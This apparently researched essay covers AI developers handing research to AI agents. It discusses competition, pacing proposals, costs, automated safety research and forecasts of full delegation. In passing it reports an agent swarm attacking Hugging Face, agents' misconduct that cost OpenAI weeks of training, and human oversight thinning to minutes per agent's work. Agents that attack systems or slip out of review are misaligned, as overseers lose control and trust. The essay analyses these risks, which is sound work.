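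The gap with China is longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the leading American company worked 20% more slowly for a year, it would lose about two and a half months of progress. It would normally still be ahead of China but might fall behind another American company. Most of the week-by-week pressure therefore comes from companies in the same country, and one law could restrain all of them.

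That law would be unpopular with investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. It also describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead in AI.

### Rivals in company rules and government policy

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made allowances for rivals' actions in their safety rules. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

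When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses are the clearest evidence that competition affects how much caution companies are willing to promise. Anthropic's change makes a pause least likely when the leaders are close together, which they usually are. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training in the summer, so it can be more careful than its policy requires. OpenAI's conditions would prevent it from quietly lowering its standards, if it keeps to them. Its clause also depends on what a rival releases. A rival could let thousands of agents do research with no human review and release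 nothing, and OpenAI might never find out.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to relieve the competitive pressure on AI companies. The newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins." According to the essay, Xi Jinping replied that the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance.

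The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who made the proposal, also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A slowdown on those terms would preserve the American lead, which makes it easier for American companies to accept and gives China a reason to refuse.

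### Attempts to slow down together

If each company cuts safety only because it expects the others to, they would all gain from agreeing not to. In late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The version quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* has 1,224 signatories. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

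The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many he had spoken to didn't want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later. The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure to race, but weaker evidence that they would accept the downsides of resisting it.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two would be well spent now because current models are informative about alignment. A pause in 2023 would have made little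 sense, in his view, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about it.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

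Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that the calls came while xAI was spending a new $20 billion investment and Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had voluntarily delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

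Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Slowing only public release would not limit delegated research. It might leave more chips for that research, because the company would have fewer customers to serve with its newest model.

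An agreement between developers to slow down or pause would face legal and practical obstacles. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Anthropic adds that a credible pause would have to cover well-funded developers in several countries and specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Developers would also need a system for verifying that the others had stopped, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and the others did the same.

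Delegation would be even harder to verify. An inspector might be able to tell from a data centre's power use that it was busy, but not whether anyone had read the agents' work before the company relied on it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

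By November, Amodei wanted legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits would affect delegated research most directly. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has taken some voluntary actions in the same direction, which he describes as first steps the company hopes to formalise.

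| Measure | Binding? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No, a public pledge | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Agreed limits on pace among companies | No | A proposal |
| Agreement with China | No | An incident hotline, with no limits on development |
| White House accord | No, voluntary | Six companies had signed |
| Legal speed limits on self-improvement | Only if a legislature passes them | An outline in Amodei's essay |

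The companies had mostly carried out the parts that did not require them to slow down, and those only partly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the evaluators' access is limited partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators can report that a company delegates too much, but they can't forbid it.

The evaluators' presence counts against the claim that one company's caution changes nothing, since OpenAI copied Anthropic's pledge almost at once. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also has to compete at the frontier to have this influence, which makes others race harder. Evaluators also slow a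 company only a little, so a rival copying a precaution that delayed it by months would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's view.

### Cheaper than researchers

Even a developer with no rivals would have reason to delegate, because researchers are scarce and expensive. According to OpenAI's October figures, the top tenth of its researchers each used at least $23,000 of agent time a day at list prices, and the rest of the top half each used at least $2,400. The average across all its researchers was therefore at least $3,260 a day for about 46 hours of agent running time, or roughly $70 an hour. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

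An agent's hourly rate leaves out the cost of its failed attempts. Consider a task that takes a researcher six hours. At $500 an hour (about $1 million a year), the task costs $3,000. Suppose an agent takes two hours at $70 an hour and succeeds 35% of the time, OpenAI's October rate for tasks of this length. Suppose also that the researcher spends half an hour on each attempt, writing the request and checking the result. Each attempt then costs $390, so a success costs about $1,100 on average.

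The agent is cheaper even though it usually fails. Nearly two-thirds of the cost of each attempt is the half hour a researcher spends checking it, so a company that wanted to save more money would try to shorten the check first. It couldn't drop the check altogether, because it would no longer know which attempts had failed.

The shortage of good researchers may be a stronger reason to delegate than their cost. A company needs months to find and train them, but it can start a thousand agents in minutes if it has the chips. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, organisations of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, while people still set the direction and judge the results. Each person would then be responsible for the work of at least 100. Even if they spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing, they would have less than five minutes for each worker's daily output. So supervision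 could be very loose even if people formally stay in charge.

An agreement between rivals would not remove this pressure. A company that had promised to improve its models more slowly would still want to do the permitted research as cheaply as possible.

### Automating safety research

Developers also want to use agents to make AI safer. OpenAI gives this as one reason for automating research, because an automated researcher could work on alignment, protect critical infrastructure and develop defences against dangerous agents. The argument is strongest if other research speeds up anyway, because safety research will fall behind if agents improve models' capabilities while only people work on safety.

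OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks the need for defensive systems is the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls the reasoning circular, because the company would be answering the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That criticism holds if the danger comes from OpenAI's own models. The argument makes more sense if the danger comes from other developers' models, but it then depends on the claim that they will go ahead regardless of what OpenAI does.

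Delegation doesn't automatically help safety research keep up with capabilities. If agents made all research five times as productive and safety work kept its share of the computing power, safety and capabilities research would both advance five times as fast, and people would have a fifth of the time to react to each new model. For safety to gain, a developer would have to move more agents into safety work, or agents would have to be better at safety research than at other research.

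AI agents may well be worse at alignment research than at capabilities research, because some alignment research can't be scored automatically and, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, its errors could go unnoticed. Much capabilities research is easier to check, because developers can measure whether a model runs faster or scores higher than before. Agents could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, even if a company assigned them equal amounts of both.

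OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It says its hopes for automated safety research do not make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

A company could separate alignment research from capabilities research by holding back its next model and having its current agents study alignment. This would fit Amodei's idea of using extra time to learn from today's models. The company would need less trust in any one result, because people would have longer to check it. But it might still give thousands of agents wide access to its models and training systems, and the more it worried about the next model, the more reason it would have to use them.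 In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's agents do their worst damage while working on a safety project.

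## Forecasts of rapid and slow delegation

Informed people have made very different forecasts from the same incentives and 2026 figures. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks AI will probably be able to replace a developer's whole research staff during 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who ran the shadow evaluation with Kirgis, expect people to keep directing AI research even if agents can do every task in it. The views behind these forecasts conflict, but both forecasts could be correct, because the first is about what AI will be able to do and the second is about who will direct the research.

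### The case for slow delegation

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan distinguished the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into products, and the diffusion of those products through the economy. Diffusion is usually the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

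The essay also expects people to stay in control. Companies have a commercial reason to control the systems they use, because poorly controlled ones make too many mistakes to be good business, and regulation can add to that incentive. As AI does more of the work, people's jobs shift towards specifying and checking it, and they keep the consequential decisions. For example, a lead at an AI developer who let agents choose the data for a core training run without a competent check could waste the whole cost of the run.

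Many readers adopted this view in 2025 because GPT-5 had disappointed them. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers may have misunderstood it. Their thesis doesn't require models to stop improving, so a stronger model doesn't refute it.

The rise in Anthropic's automation index was a harder test of Narayanan's view. He answered that people were conflating handing a task to AI, automating that task, automating a whole process, faster progress, and an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster but still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects much the same at AI developers as the share of work at AL4 approaches 100%.

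He expects no sudden change even if AI does every task without help. He thinks people can give AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will do the work between the tasks themselves. In the duplicate filter example, agents might carry out all six phases while a person notices that another team is about to replace the dataset. This kind of work is hard to write down, so people remain a bottleneck.

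Narayanan welcomes that bottleneck because it leaves people in control. He also accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its own successors, could take that control away, and he suggests regulating it. So he does not claim that commercial incentives alone would stop a developer from closing the loop.

He and Kapoor expect other obstacles too. On AI as Normal Technology, they argue that some bottlenecks are invisible until research reaches them, as the need for high-quality training environments was. But if the remaining bottlenecks prove easy to remove, they would expect dramatic returns from automation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. That is some evidence against their argument about hidden bottlenecks, though outsiders can't check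 it because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar forecast. He calculates that the feedback between better AI and faster research would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The rough calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' model gave a much smaller shortfall, but it relied on staff's estimates of their own productivity. Naam still expects very fast progress, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. If he is right about the feedback, a developer that removed people from its research would gain only a limited lead over its rivals, so it would have less reason to take the risk.

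### The case for rapid delegation

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose if it had to pick between human workers and AI. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

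In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated when the first milestone would arrive from the growth of coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u and the milestone requires U, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rate at which the gains reported by Anthropic's staff had grown, the wait falls to about 15 months.

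The group got similar dates when it extrapolated developers' revenue or METR's time horizons instead. Kokotajlo found the agreement mildly reassuring. But the three methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the inputs. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what it already believed.

METR's November report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate from the report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually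 all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

They tried several methods, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method extends Anthropic's automation index and gives late 2027, but the date depends heavily on the curve used. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of AL4 work to other work grows at a constant percentage rate, passes 90% by February 2027. Neither projection shows when a company could do without the people who supervise AL4 work.

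The forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate. Lorica notes that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.3 (1 + 0.8 × 0.4). Ryan Greenblatt had expected up to that much before the report, so a forecaster who trusted the 1.4 figure would have little reason to bring dates forward. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

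Others also came to expect faster progress. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030 and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

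In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated about a 30% chance that an AI system would be built with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman has called this an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

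### What each forecast is about

Mowshowitz points out that people use the word "timelines" for many different events, from the first system with some ability to the moment when people can no longer change course. The most important distinction for delegation is whether a forecast is about agents being able to do the research, agents actually doing it, or people no longer directing it.

Clark's forecast, as The Decoder reports it, is about a model built without human involvement, while OpenAI describes its future AI researcher as working "under human supervision." OpenAI says that going beyond that should depend on democratic decisions and on whether it can preserve human control.

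In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts on the broader question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, is 2047. Someone who accepted both of the experts' medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

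| Forecast | Event | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 | Agents able to do the research |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Agents doing the research under supervision |
| Clark | About 60% by the end of 2028 for an AI system built without people | People no longer taking part |
| Narayanan | No sudden change even if AI does every task | People still directing |
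| Naam | Feedback 5–10 times too weak to sustain itself | The speed of progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, with a median of 2050 if it arrives this century | AI able to do almost every office job |

Suppose a developer's agents become better at AI research in December 2027 than the best human team working without AI. The company would rather lose its human researchers than the agents, but it can keep both. It keeps 500 researchers, who set the goals for each model, settle disputes over chips and approve every core training run. By March 2028 the agents do every research task anybody can specify. Progress is three times as fast as in 2025, but it stops accelerating because approvals and large experiments still take time. The agents remain mediocre at psychotherapy and a few other occupations until 2050.

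In this story, the AI Futures Project is right about the Superhuman AI Researcher, OpenAI meets its target, and Narayanan, Naam and the expert panel are right too. The event Clark forecast has not happened by the end of 2028, but he gave that outcome a probability of about 40%. No two of the forecasts in the table contradict each other, although the AI Futures Project would find the story unlikely because it expects superhuman researchers to produce much more general AI soon afterwards.

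The main disagreement is about what a company does once its agents are good enough, and how much faster its research then becomes. The AI Futures Project mostly leaves the company's decision out of its forecasts. Since August, it has stated that these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though its authors urge an industry-wide pause. The forecast dates are therefore much better evidence of when developers might face the decision to delegate fully than of what they would decide. To predict that decision, people who expect rapid delegation rely mainly on the argument that competition will force companies to delegate.

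Narayanan and Kapoor predict how organisations decide, but a frontier developer is unusual. It doesn't have to wait for a supplier, its staff know the technology better than anyone, and it can adapt the product to its own work within days. Few laws restrict what it does internally. The decades factories took to reorganise around electricity are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI company will reorganise around its own agents.

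### How earlier predictions have done

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rapid takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, with more data, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

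These averages combine very different results. Second Thoughts objected that benchmarks and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%, while AI's effect on the speed of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. One of the authors replied that developers' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen, and OpenBrain has better security than Anthropic and OpenAI have against today's agents.

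In November, Lifland and colleagues judged the AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic to be five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, their estimates of research speed went from far behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it. AI may have become that much more useful, but the swing also shows how little anyone knew about uplift at the start of the year.

If they are right, Anthropic had about as much acceleration in November 2026 as OpenBrain has in April 2027, but its agents still had authority closer to what OpenBrain's agents have in January. The scenario therefore seems to place the benefits of agents too late and to overstate how much authority a company must hand over to get them.

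Naam thinks the scenario and METR's tests both greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. From Google's and OpenAI's published figures, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate already allows for vague requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results would give nearly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times Naam's estimate, and Naam considers the scenario's figure more than 100 times too long.

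Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster, and the full factor of ten would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also puts the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work inside AI companies at two- or threefold. Redwood saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly, whereas Naam finds that it grows every month. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is the more important one, because a constant gap would delay the forecasts by only a few doublings.

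In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined the intern and judged the result by its own measurements. The definition includes some tasks that take a few days but sets no minimum success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and 35% of tasks twice as long. If the success rate kept falling by 11 percentage points each time task length doubled, the agents would complete only about one in eight three-day tasks alone. OpenAI's claim can be true at that rate, since an intern works under direction, but it is little evidence of whether the company will have an automated researcher by March 2028.

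The slow view has been only partly right about AI developers. Its account of gradual adoption fits Anthropic and OpenAI poorly, since agents took over much of the work there within months. Narayanan and Kapoor were closer on control, since people at both companies still direct the research. Agents' misconduct also proved bad for business, and OpenAI lost weeks of training to it. But the company responded mostly by adding automated monitors, whereas the essay had expected control to make up a growing share of people's work.

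Experts who expect slow progress have also tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to doubt the panel's date of 2050, but a weaker reason to expect rapid delegation, because benchmarks don't measure which decisions managers let an agent make.

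Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also changed their dates repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median dates as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, though they did not always refer to the same event. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved up to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. The group deserves credit for publishing its changes in both directions, but its dates could move by years again after another report.

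### What would tell the two views apart by the end of 2028

Some figures would do very little to settle whether delegation will be rapid or slow. If Anthropic rated half its research at AL5, that would be consistent with Narayanan's view, which already allows for AI doing every task. A developer with superhuman AI researchers might also keep hiring human ones, because people and agents together could still do better than agents alone.

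The table lists observations that would be more informative. The expectations follow from each side's general argument, but few of the people involved have committed to them in this form.

| Observation | Latest value | If delegation is rapid | If delegation is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress | About twice its earlier rate | Keeps rising as agents take on more | Levels off, even with most tasks automated |
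| 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | About 16 minutes, by Naam's estimate | Many hours | An hour or two |
| Headcount an OpenAI team would give up to keep its agents | 40% | Approaches 100% | Stays well below 100% |
| Central ideas in new models | Mostly from people | Mostly from agents | Mostly from people, with agents improving them |
| Response to a serious incident | More automated monitoring | Still more automation | More decisions go back to people |

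Tracking the 80% horizon should distinguish between the rapid and slow forecasts quite soon. If the horizon doubled every four months from October 2026, it would reach about 17 hours after two years, compared with about an hour if it doubled once a year. OpenAI already publishes most of the data needed to calculate it, though changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort the trend.

METR's measure of pace is closer to what the two sides disagree about, but one company's results are not enough. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's recent progress was catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even if training compute did not cause the acceleration, running more experiments or hiring more people could have. A second assessment at Anthropic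 and a first one at OpenAI, both with fewer redactions, could show whether progress keeps accelerating when those inputs grow steadily.

Nobody yet publishes how often people reject what agents propose. Suppose agents propose 1,000 experiments a month at a developer and people reject 200 of them. If rejections fell to two a month while the proposals became more important, people would have stopped directing the research in practice, even if they were still formally in charge. A low number of rejections would be ambiguous, like a monitor's low block rate, so the company would have to plant some bad proposals to find out whether its reviewers were still reading them.
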